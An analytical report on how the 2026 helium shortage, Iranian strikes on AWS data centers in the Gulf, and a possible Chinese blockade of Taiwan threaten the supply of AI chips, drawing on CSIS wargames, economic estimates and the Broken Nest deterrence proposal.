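The shortage worried executives well into the summer. *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Intel's CEO had called helium an overlooked bottleneck. On July 10, China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks in the Middle East to ease quickly, and warned that it could tighten the market further.

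By then, buyers had largely switched suppliers. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, with 81 million cubic meters in 2025. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) used customs data to show that by mid-July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for all three. Algeria and Russia are the other large producers, but American and European sanctions cover Russian helium.

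The switch to US helium replaced one dependence with another. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) and *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) both raised this concern at the end of July. For US allies, the United States is a politically safer source than a plant within range of Iranian drones. However, a technical failure, export restriction or trade dispute in one country could now affect most of the world's advanced fabs at once.

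Supply was still tight in October, when the US Energy Department classed helium as a critical material. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the administration's policy as freeing America from foreign sources of such materials. Foreign buyers have more reason than the United States to worry about depending on imported helium. *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) described Europe as short of helium at the time.

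### The warnings and what happened

Forecasters had disagreed from the start. In mid-March TSMC and Taiwanese officials offered reassurance, while investors and industry executives told Bloomberg Law that the risks were growing, including that of costlier electricity in Taiwan (*Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply*, 2026). In June Kara gave one of the gloomiest warnings, that the fabs' reserves were almost gone, that South Korean memory makers faced severe cuts, and that delivery times for low-priority consumer chips would probably pass 52 weeks in the third quarter. Kara also thought a physical shortage of finished AI chips was likely to follow within a year.

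Hutcheson (2026) had predicted the opposite on March 31 in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*. Hutcheson, an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, looked at nine earlier disasters in the industry, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after a disaster, chip sales averaged slightly above their five-year moving average. Unit shipments were also about half a percent above their own five-year average, so sales had not held up just because higher prices offset a fall in output. Hutcheson attributed this to chipmakers' purchasing managers being very good at finding substitutes.

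There are only nine cases, and Hutcheson concedes that the monthly differences could be noise. The baseline also makes a slump harder to see, because a moving average centered on the disaster includes the months after it. Unlike a factory that has burned down, a helium plant in a war zone may be attacked again during repairs.

Even so, Hutcheson's forecast was more accurate. At the end of July, Wang found that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions from the helium shortage. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were still full in the second quarter, and SK hynix reported a record quarter in October. No fab is known to have cut output for lack of helium, although Wang's finding doesn't rule out small or unannounced cuts. AI chips and memory were scarce throughout 2026, as Kara predicted, but demand already exceeded capacity before the war, so the scarcity is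 weak evidence that the helium shortage caused it.

The fabs may have coped because, by Kara's own figures, enough helium remained to supply them. Even if 38 percent of world supply was lost, 62 percent remained, and chipmaking normally uses 24 percent. Since fabs had priority over most other buyers, there was enough for them in principle, provided that suppliers could find containers, purify the gas to the required grade and deliver it in time. The claim that reserves had almost run out by late May may also have been based more on calculation than on measurement. A fab with 60 to 90 days of helium at the beginning of March would run out in May only if it received nothing in the meantime.

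This adaptation depended on open ports in Asia. Ships could still carry American helium across the Pacific, and a fab could get it by outbidding a hard drive maker. Under a blockade of Taiwan, suppliers would have helium but could not deliver it, even to fabs that paid more or moved up their priority list. Containers waiting offshore would start venting the gas after five to seven weeks.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

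Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents out computing power from groups of data centers that it calls regions. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, explains that each region contains several availability zones, which are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and networks. This design lets a region keep working if it loses one zone. The UAE region has three zones.

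Iran appears to have first hit one of these sites on the afternoon of March 1, 2026, though sources disagree. The public notices of AWS (2026) report that objects struck a data center in the UAE at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time that day, which was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. A copy of the notices with times in UTC, IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), shows the first alert about 20 minutes later. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also gives March 1 but puts the strike before dawn, possibly because the Pacific time was read as local time. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, refers to an initial attack on April 30. That is the date of a later AWS update, and Fortune (2026) was already reporting damage to three AWS sites on March 3.

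The notices also show how AWS's expectations worsened:

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region | AWS's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One zone struck and on fire; firefighters cut the power | Working normally | Recovery in several hours |
| March 2 | Second zone loses power | One zone loses power after a drone lands nearby | At least a day |
| April 30 | Unable to support customers reliably | Unavailable after the loss of a second zone | Several months |
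| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone lost; work continues on the other two | All data held only in this region lost | UAE update in "the coming months"; Bahrain update in early 2027 |

On March 1, AWS told customers to use the other two zones in the UAE, and those who already ran their software across several zones were unaffected. About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone failed, and AWS's main storage service, which can survive the loss of one zone but not two, began to fail as well. Until then, moving to a neighboring zone had looked safe, although Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes the strikes as simultaneous. The first alerts for the second UAE zone and for Bahrain came three minutes apart, so neither country could serve as the backup for the other.

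The damage disrupted everyday services. Christian, an analyst at the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, lists outages at three large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. Government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country, so some customers could not legally restore their services from abroad even if the technology allowed it.

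Customers in Bahrain had more warning, because AWS urged them to leave after it lost one zone in March, and most had done so before the second zone failed in April. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported more disruption from drones on March 24. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the loss is limited to one of three zones in the UAE but covers the entire region in Bahrain. Both incidents were still open on AWS's dashboard in mid-November.

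Iran hit the Bahrain site again on July 21, after a ceasefire agreed in June had collapsed. Tom's Hardware reports that Iranian state media claimed cruise missiles had destroyed the site, and Egypt Independent cites satellite images showing extensive damage. The region had already been offline for about three months, so the missiles can't have interrupted much service, but they could have ruined equipment that AWS hoped to repair. In explaining the lost data, AWS mentions the damage of March and April but not the July strike.

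Iran and the United States had hit at least five data centers by early August, according to Egypt Independent, including one in Iran that American forces struck. Physical attacks on data centers were new in 2026, although hackers had targeted them for years.

It is unclear how much AI computing capacity the strikes destroyed. AWS listed Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and build AI models, among the affected services, but its notices don't include the number of AI chips in the damaged buildings. Most of the reported harm was to ordinary cloud services. The strikes are better evidence of how vulnerable data centers are than of what would happen if a large stock of AI chips were lost.

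### The argument that data centers are military targets

Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. After the July strike, Iran said it had attacked the site again because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

The claim has some basis. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that generally opposes American military intervention, says the US military reportedly used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in Iran. The magazine concludes that Washington made civilian data centers part of its war effort by running military work on the same cloud. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,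 Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that analysts saw the strikes as a sign of AI's growing strategic role.

Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with that advantage. A Pentagon contract with Amazon doesn't meet this test by itself, because Amazon has data centers on several continents and the Pentagon's work could have been running in any of them. To show that the buildings in the UAE and Bahrain were lawful targets, Iran would need evidence of how those buildings were used. The US military did not disclose whether the March strikes affected its operations, but the strikes plainly harmed banks and payment systems.

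The July strike is harder to justify than the March ones because the data center was offline and so was not processing intelligence. If Iran argued that it wanted to prevent repairs, that argument would again depend on what the site would have done once repaired.

However, it's hard to prove that a building has no military use. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centers aren't labeled as holding military data and that one building can hold both military and civilian data. An operator can also move work between sites in minutes without anyone outside noticing. Governments could weaken Iran's argument by keeping military computing in separate, declared facilities, though these would then be obvious targets. Separation might not have protected Amazon. Reddie thought that to Tehran, Amazon might as well be flying an American flag, and Iran was also attacking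 refineries and tourist sites to cause economic pain. The American strike on an Iranian data center makes it harder for Washington to argue that data centers should be off limits.

### What could protect a data center

Air defense is the most direct protection, but interceptors are limited, and Gulf states also needed them for cities, bases, refineries and ports. The first drone in the Bahrain strike disabled a zone without hitting the data center, so a defender has to protect the power supply and cooling equipment as well as the building with the chips. Fire is a further danger, and the water used to fight it added to the damage at AWS's sites.

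Stronger walls would help only a little. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described data centers to CNN as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, with few ways to harden them against bombs and drones. The UAE has considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This would shield the chips, but they turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so some cooling equipment would have to stay on the surface, along with some power lines. A cheap drone could still shut the site down by hitting these. The operator could then repair the damage without replacing the chips, which is a big advantage when chips are hard to buy.

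Spare capacity in another country worked best. AWS reports that most customers in both regions resumed operations elsewhere by copying data that was still accessible or restoring backups. Christian expects more companies to pay for a second region, and some to keep their backup with a different cloud provider. Governments may also have to amend data laws so that banks and public agencies can store copies abroad.

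This protects data much better than it protects compute. A company can keep copies of a file in Frankfurt and London at modest cost, but a second set of AI chips costs as much as the first. If every chip elsewhere is busy, moving the work means displacing someone else's. On the first day, before the second zone failed, AWS warned that extra demand in the remaining zones could delay customers seeking new machines, and suggested that they try other types. Those customers were moving ordinary cloud work out of one zone. A government that lost a large AI site would face the same problem with much scarcer machines, and would need to have decided beforehand whose work would stop.

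Insurance is also becoming harder to get. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects and some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. A campus drawing 5 gigawatts would hold 2.5 million AI chips if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, used 2 kilowatts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $75 billion. Insurance for that amount would be difficult to arrange, and even after a payout the owner would have to wait for replacement chips alongside other buyers.

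Christian notes that cloud companies have traditionally chosen sites based on distance from users, cost and local regulation, and argues that they should now consider the threat of war too. Choosing safer sites may be easier for AI than for banking, because the chips that train a model don't need to be near the people who will use it. A company can train in a safer country and keep only the services that need quick responses near their users. But the Gulf attracts training because it has cheap energy and willing investors.

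### What the war did to plans for AI chips in the Gulf

Before the war, the Gulf was becoming the third major center of AI computing, after the United States and China. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, Gulf governments pledged more than $2 trillion in investment, and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, and Amazon pledged $5.3 billion for Saudi Arabia. To get access to American chips, the Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei. The UAE also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip supply chains.

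Responsible Statecraft argues that this condition made the Gulf's data centers targets by requiring governments to choose a side. It notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on Iran's list. The argument is plausible for G42, but less so for the whole region. Iran also attacked oil facilities and tourist sites that had nothing to do with chips, and Gulf states had hosted American bases long before they bought AI processors. A Gulf data center full of Huawei chips might have been safer from Iran, but American export policy was partly intended to prevent such data centers from being built.

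The clearest sign of trouble is at the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI was expected to take 20 percent of its capacity, but Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had still not signed a lease. The war may not be the only reason, since OpenAI had also not signed in the nine months between the announcement and the first strike, and large data center deals are often delayed. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a reprint of the Journal's article, describes the attacks as a test of the region's ambitions. That is fair, because the plans are delayed but not cancelled. Gulf governments still want the projects and have the money for them. AWS has promised to stay in both countries, though it has given no date for reopening either region.

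Before the war, the debate over export licenses was mostly about diversion to China. American officials now also have to consider the risk that chips will be destroyed in the data centers where they are installed. Strikes also make diversion harder to detect, because inspectors can't easily tell which chips in a burned-out hall were destroyed and which were taken. Chips that haven't yet shipped are much easier to protect. Nvidia could redirect a Gulf order at little cost to itself, because buyers elsewhere are waiting for every AI processor. Most of the loss would fall on the Gulf states that had planned their economies around the chips.

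## A Chinese blockade of Taiwan in wargames

Asian fabs got through the helium shortage of 2026 because ships could still reach them. A Chinese blockade would keep ships away from Taiwan, and the island would run short of fuel for its power stations as well as gases and chemicals for its fabs. No country has blockaded a major chipmaker, so planners rely on wargames, in which players make decisions and a set of rules determines the results. The most detailed public study is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It reports on 26 games set in 2028 and takes no position on how likely a blockade is or whether the United States should defend Taiwan.

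### How the games worked

Every game begins with China declaring a zone around Taiwan and ordering ships that enter it to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection. Taiwan resists. What happens next depends on how much force each side is willing to use:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan's forces stay in or near its own waters; the US stays out |
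| 2 | Submarines and mines attack ships bound for Taiwan | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that interfere with merchant ships; the US stays out |
| 3 | Missiles and aircraft openly attack merchant ships and their escorts inside the zone | US forces fight alongside Taiwan, but only inside the zone |
| 4 | Attacks on Taiwan itself, US forces and possibly Japan | US forces also strike outside the zone, including mainland China |

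In 21 of the games, Cancian and colleagues fixed both levels in advance to see where each pairing would lead if neither side changed course. They left out pairings with an obvious winner. In the other five, players could escalate, back down or negotiate. The rules excluded nuclear weapons. The fixed games lasted 20 weekly turns, and each week the models calculated which merchant ships were available, how much cargo reached Taiwan, and how that cargo affected the island's electricity and economy.

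Normal commercial shipping to Taiwan stops at once, even at the lowest level. The shipping experts whom Cancian and colleagues interviewed all expected commercial lines to obey China's instructions. Almost all charter contracts also cancel a ship's insurance in the area if major powers start fighting each other. Most cargo for Taiwan therefore goes to Japan, where port crews move it onto ships that Taiwan or the United States controls. Those ships follow the Japanese islands southwest to Yonaguni and then cross about 70 miles of open water. They have little chance of hiding, since in the model China had a 91 percent chance of identifying a ship near Guam within four hours, even with its transmitters off.

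### Fuel, electricity and the fabs

Taiwan imports about 98 percent of its energy. Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas and another 30 percent from coal, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025), a study from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington. In the CSIS games, gas ran out after about ten days. Without resupply, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20.

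Other published figures for gas are higher. Singleton and colleagues give a few weeks, and an older CSIS feature, *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, gives less than two months for coal and gas. Some of the difference may come from counting what the tanks can hold instead of what is normally in them.

Cancian and colleagues also calculated that if nothing got through the blockade, Taiwan's electricity would fall to 20 percent of its normal level in week nine, when the coal ran out (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). In week eight, Taiwan would still have about 80 percent if it had built up its stocks and made other preparations, but would already be down to 20 percent if it had moved further from coal and nuclear power toward gas and renewables.

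CSIS describes 20 percent as only enough for emergency services. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) adds that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. Fabs could run short of power much earlier. Singleton and colleagues ran an exercise in the summer of 2025 with teams for China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other partners. They concluded that cutting off nearly all gas imports would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid, and that its leaders would eventually have to choose whether to power homes and hospitals or chipmakers.

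Suppose the fabs need a tenth of Taiwan's normal electricity. If the supply fell by half, they would use a fifth of what was left, and the government could keep them running by cutting off other users. If it fell to 20 percent of normal, they would use half of what was left, and hospitals and water pumps would have to share the rest. The government might still favor the fabs for a while, because chip exports give other countries a reason to help. But a fab with power could still run out of chemicals. In one CSIS game, imports of other goods fell further than electricity did, because Taiwan had smaller stocks of them.

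Taiwan's government says the supply chain is more resilient than such warnings suggest. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, said that a complete cutoff of Taiwan's energy could hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression. He added that a fab that stops usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal, according to Sun Media's *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險* (2026). Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs replied on July 19 that the industry had kept producing through strong earthquakes, pandemic shipping disruptions and several international energy crises. It added that Taiwan's chip supply chain had never been completely interrupted, the Central News Agency reported.

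The ministry's examples are good evidence that Taiwanese engineers can restart fabs quickly after a short stoppage, but they reveal little about a blockade, because ships could still deliver fuel in all of those crises. Ships could also still deliver fuel during the 2026 Gulf war, which shut down production in Qatar, a major supplier of Taiwan's gas. On July 27, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea, Taiwan brought forward its oil and gas planning for the winter. Domestic supply was stable and consumers had noticed little, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*. Taiwan could look for gas from other countries that summer, but under a blockade it would depend on what was already in its tanks and whatever the convoys brought.

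### The convoy battles

In the wargames, Taiwan's own forces could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and militia but struggled against submarines and mines. China destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan, even when the United States sent munitions and Taiwan made a maximum effort. Commercial insurance breaks down in practice once losses approach 10 percent, so governments would have to insure or own the ships. Cancian and colleagues concluded that if China used military force, the United States would have to fight or accept Taiwan's surrender on Chinese terms.

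When the United States did fight, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios. In one game with both sides at level 3, electricity fell to 35 percent of normal, and in one week no cargo arrived. By the end of the 20 weeks, convoys had restored electricity and imports. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

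The outcome was much worse in a game where China bombed Taiwan's grid and struck American air bases in Japan and Guam, while the United States held back from striking bases on the Chinese mainland. The coalition lost 33 warships, including two aircraft carriers, and 153 merchant ships. Taiwan could meet only 24 percent of its electricity demand.

The rules for bombing show why the grid is an attractive target. Each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of capacity, and repair crews can restore 1,738 megawatts a week, so about 210 tons a week would cancel out all the repairs. In the model, hardening Taiwan's power system and improving its repair capability halves the damage per ton and doubles the repair rate, so China would need about 850 tons a week. These numbers are the researchers' assumptions for the games, but they give a sense of how much hardening could achieve.

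Players in the five open games were reluctant to escalate, but they kept answering one small move with another. Two games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

Most of the recommendations follow from the shortage of ships and fuel:

- **Ships.** Taiwan should pass laws that let it requisition ships its companies own but register abroad, and both governments should contract for gas tankers before a crisis. Taiwan has only two such tankers under its own flag in the standard scenario. Governments should also plan to replace commercial insurance.
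- **Power.** Taiwan should store more fuel, harden the grid, decide in advance who gets scarce supplies and keep its last nuclear plant open. (The plant closed in May 2025, before the study came out.)
- **Military and diplomatic plans.** The US Navy should practice escorting convoys, which it has rarely done since the Cold War, and plan with Japan for the use of its ports and bases. Washington and Taipei should prepare offers that would let Beijing end the blockade and claim success.

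A bonus of $10,000 per trip for every sailor on a weekly convoy of 50 ships would cost $300 million over 20 weeks, which is cheap compared with a war. Gas tankers are harder to get because few are for sale and they need specialized crews.

### What the games leave out about chips

Cancian and colleagues studied only the military campaign and its effects on Taiwan. They mention TSMC's dominance in advanced chips, but they don't model what the rest of the world would lose if TSMC's fabs stopped. Their main recommendations don't cover how to keep fabs supplied or get finished chips out of Taiwan.

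Getting chips out of Taiwan may be easier than getting supplies in. The study finds that an airlift could keep people alive but could not save the economy, because fuel is too heavy. Taiwan would need at least 43,000 tons of supplies a day, and a C-17 military transport carries about 40 tons. But the planes would fly home mostly empty, leaving room for chips. If a packed AI processor weighed 2 kilograms, one C-17 could take out 20,000, worth $600 million at $30,000 each. China would have to tolerate the flights, and it might accept food deliveries but not chip exports. The fabs would also need enough electricity and materials to keep making chips.

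An earlier game, described in CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), did track chip output, along with demand and the health of companies, over four turns that each represented a year. Its 30 participants from government, industry and civil society played through a crisis in which corrupted code stopped production at three TSMC fabs for two months. But the game kept China below the threshold of war and CNAS ran it only once, so it can't show how long a blockade would stop the fabs.

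### What a halt would do to compute

The effect on compute depends on how fast the stock of AI chips would otherwise have grown. If it would have doubled every *d* months, a production halt of *m* months leaves it at 2^(−*m*/*d*) of the expected level. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI compute had been doubling about every seven months since 2022. Its earlier estimate, for Nvidia chips alone, was ten months. The table uses both:

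| Length of halt | Share of expected compute, doubling every 7 months | Share of expected compute, doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 87% |
| 5 months | 61% | 71% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% |
| 24 months | 9% | 19% |

During a one-year halt, a stock of 100 units would stay at 100 instead of growing to 328 at the faster rate. Companies would have 30 percent of the stock they had expected. The existing chips would still work, but companies would lose a year of growth and the replacements for chips that fail.

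A blockade stops chip production for longer than it stops ships. If the fabs closed for eight weeks before convoys restored power, then took Gelsinger's figure of 90 days to recover, the disruption would last about five months. Even a fairly successful defense of Taiwan could therefore leave the world with 61 percent of the compute it had expected. The loss would be smaller if engineers restarted the fabs faster, as the ministry's earthquake examples suggest they might.

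The formula assumes that all new chips come from Taiwan, which overstates the loss. If fabs elsewhere supplied 10 percent of new compute, the stock would grow to 123 units after a year, or 37 percent of the expected level. Chips already on their way to data centers would also delay the start of the shortage. But if 5 percent of the old chips failed during the year and nobody could replace them, the stock would be 29 percent of the expected level instead of 30. The expected level is itself uncertain, because shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow growth even without a blockade.

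Every country that buys AI chips from Taiwan would bear this loss, including neutral ones. American companies would be in the best position, since they already own most of the world's AI compute and could move it to urgent work. A country that had planned to build its first large data centers that year would have almost no existing compute to use instead. China would also lose its supply from Taiwan, but fabs on the mainland could keep working as long as they had spare parts and materials. Although their output is small, China would gain ground on its rivals while Taiwan produced nothing.

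### A reserve of AI chips

Governments could stockpile AI chips for emergencies, as they do oil. As noted earlier, Martin and colleagues doubted that stockpiling would work for chips in general. AI chips are somewhat better suited to it, because a few chip models provide most AI computing power and the chips take up little space.

A million AI chips, about a third of the number analysts expected Google to produce in 2026, would cost $30 billion at $30,000 each, plus the servers and networking equipment needed to use them. Running them would take about 2 gigawatts, at 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling. Space might be easier to find than expected, because if production halted, new data centers would lack the chips they were built to hold.

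Aging is a bigger problem. Oil in a reserve is still as useful after ten years, but chips fall behind newer ones. If the world's stock of compute doubles every seven months, a reserve that starts at 10 percent of it would fall to 3 percent after a year and less than 1 percent after two. The holder could sell the older chips each year and buy new ones. If the chips lost 30 percent of their value annually, this would cost $9 billion a year for a $30 billion reserve. The cost could be lower during a shortage, when old chips hold their value well, but that is also when leaving a million chips unused in a warehouse does the most harm.

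A government could avoid this waste by reserving access to chips that are already running. The United States does something similar with merchant ships through the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, in which shipping companies promise part of their capacity in an emergency and get priority for government cargo in peacetime. Cloud companies could accept similar terms in exchange for government contracts. This would cost far less than a stockpile and keep the hardware up to date, but it would not add any compute, so the government would have to take any chips it claimed from paying customers.

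This arrangement suits the United States, where the largest owners of AI compute are based. Allies with few data centers of their own have more reason to buy spare chips or pay for a share in a joint reserve. Members of a joint reserve would have to agree beforehand on who could draw from it first, since they would all want chips at the same time.

A chip reserve could supply armed forces and emergency services or replace failed hardware, but even a large one could not replace a year of growth. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, spares equal to 10 percent of a data center's fleet would cover about two years of failures.

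### What the lost production would cost

Cancian and colleagues compare estimates of the economic damage from a conflict over Taiwan by the research firm Rhodium Group, Bloomberg and RAND. The scenarios differ so much that the totals do too:

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium, 2022 | China blockades Taiwan without lethal force | $2 trillion, about 2% of world output |
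| Bloomberg, 2024 | China blockades Taiwan; the United States responds with sanctions but doesn't fight | $5 trillion, about 4% |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | China attacks; the United States fights, and its allies join in sanctions | $10 trillion |
| Cancian and colleagues, based on RAND, 2016 | A severe war lasting a year | Up to 15% of world output |

RAND estimated losses only for the United States and China. Its estimates were about 50 percent higher than those in Bloomberg's war scenario, so Cancian and colleagues inferred that the global loss might be higher too. For comparison, they cite estimated losses of 0.7 to 1.5 percent of world output from the war in Ukraine and 8.5 percent from the pandemic.

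Besides the value of Taiwan's chips, these totals include lost trade with China, which would be enormous in any war, and some include the effects of sanctions. AI chips would directly account for a fairly small part of the totals. The almost $700 billion that five American companies planned to invest in 2026 is about a third of Rhodium's estimate and 7 percent of Bloomberg's figure for a war. Much of the damage from missing chips would come from manufacturers being unable to finish cars, phones and machines.

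The estimates for a blockade are probably too low if it is tight. Rhodium describes its figure as a minimum. Most economic models handle a fall in demand better than a missing part that stops a whole factory. Bloomberg's blockade scenario also has Taiwan losing only 12 percent of its output, which is hard to reconcile with the CSIS calculation that electricity would fall to 20 percent after nine weeks without imports. Bloomberg must have assumed that the blockade was looser or shorter, or that Taiwan kept most of its economy running.

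Gelsinger's comparison with the Great Depression goes beyond the published estimates, at least for the United States. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. The studies that Cancian and colleagues reviewed suggest a loss of up to 5 to 10 percent in a year-long shooting war, which would still be a very deep recession.

### Whether chips justify fighting for Taiwan

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's plan to spend $250 billion on ten American plants but worries about its political effect. The investment could give Washington a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and Goldstein compares it to "a large bribe" meant to secure American military help. Goldstein argues that the United States should not risk war near China's coast with a nuclear power that cares deeply about Taiwan, for interests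 that matter little to most Americans.

At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, argued that the United States has even less at stake in a blockade than in an invasion. Ships could go around the area, as they did when attacks closed off the Red Sea, and the United States would lose access only to Taiwan's own ports. Investment elsewhere could make up for the lost chips. Kavanagh would have the United States send supplies and support diplomacy but keep its forces out.

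The usual reply, that the economic loss would come whether or not the United States fights, is correct but incomplete. Bloomberg's scenario puts the loss at $5 trillion with no American forces taking part. Rerouting ships would protect trade with Japan and South Korea but would not help fabs in Taiwan. Investment would help over a decade but do little in the first year.

However, the reply doesn't show that fighting would reduce the loss. Bloomberg's estimate doubles when the United States joins the war, although part of the increase comes from the scenario's more violent Chinese attack. Military action would help the chip supply only if it reopened the route to Taiwan before the fabs and the grid were badly damaged, and the US government couldn't know at the start whether it would. In the CSIS games, convoys restored power when the fighting stayed at sea, but when China bombed the grid,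 Taiwan had only a quarter of the electricity it needed, even with American help.

Goldstein and Kavanagh's case is weaker on deterrence, because they mostly ask what the United States should do once a blockade has begun. If the prospect of American intervention keeps China from trying, the world avoids both the war and the shortage, and a promise to stay out would give up that chance. But a threat only deters if Beijing believes Washington would carry it out, despite losses that both skeptics consider too high.

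People also give reasons other than chips for defending Taiwan. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, who spoke alongside Kavanagh, was less concerned with Taiwan's value to the American economy than with what China might do next if it could change borders without resistance. That argument would apply even if Taiwan made no chips. For someone who rejects it, the chips alone are a weak reason to start a war that could destroy the fabs. They are a much better reason to pay for gas tankers, fuel storage and a stronger grid beforehand, which would help Taiwan hold out whether or not American forces came.

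If Taiwan gave in instead, the blockade would end and the fabs could probably restart within months. Foreign customers might get their chips again, but on terms that Beijing could influence.

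## Keeping Taiwan's chip plants out of Chinese hands

If Taiwan surrendered to a blockade or lost a short war, China could take over working fabs. Taiwan and its allies could prevent this by destroying or disabling the plants. Some strategists think preparing to do so would also make an invasion less likely, because Beijing would know it couldn't capture a working chip industry. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal.

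### The Broken Nest argument

The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris want China's leaders to expect that invading Taiwan would destroy what they hoped to gain from it.

A defender can deter an attack by persuading the attacker that it would fail (deterrence by denial) or that, even if it succeeded, it would do the attacker more harm than good (deterrence by punishment). "Denial" here means stopping an invasion force, not disabling a fab, so "deterrence by defense" is a clearer name.

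McKinney and Harris doubt that deterrence by defense still works. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. If the United States built up its forces, China would respond, and they don't think Washington could easily win that arms race. They also think Beijing has reason to doubt that the United States would fight a war that could turn nuclear. Even if the United States won, its forces would be left defending Taiwan indefinitely.

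The military premise is the weakest part of the argument. The 14-hour figure comes from one unnamed analyst, and it is a target that China's military may not be able to meet. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) disagreed that China could already invade and conquer the island. McKinney later took a similar view, saying on ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)* that an invasion "would be incredibly hard". If China's chances were poor, a threat of punishment could still help, but there would be less reason to rely on it instead of a stronger defense.

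McKinney and Harris emphasize the destruction of TSMC's plants more than any other punishment. They call TSMC China's most important chip supplier and cite a figure that domestic production covered only 6 percent of the chips China used in 2020. If the plants went offline, China's high-tech industries would stop in the middle of a major war effort, and the economic damage would outlast the fighting by years. They expect this to worry the Communist Party because its legitimacy depends partly on economic growth.

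Cliff describes the model of Beijing's decision that the article implies, which can be written as a formula. Beijing invades if *pV* − *C* is greater than *S*, where *p* is the probability that an invasion would succeed, *V* is the value to Beijing of taking Taiwan, *C* is the harm to China from the war and its consequences, and *S* is the value to Beijing of leaving the dispute unresolved. A stronger defense lowers *p*. Destroying TSMC's plants lowers *V*, because China can no longer hope to capture them, and raises *C*, because Chinese companies lose a supplier. McKinney and Harris also want Washington to raise *S* by stating clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwan's independence.

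A threat only works if Beijing believes it, so McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that goes off once Taiwan confirms an invasion, along with public statements by Taiwan's leaders that they would never let an adversary take the industry. The United States would announce plans to take in chip engineers. Taiwan could also prepare missile strikes on fabs in mainland China, and the United States and South Korea could plan to cut off chip exports.

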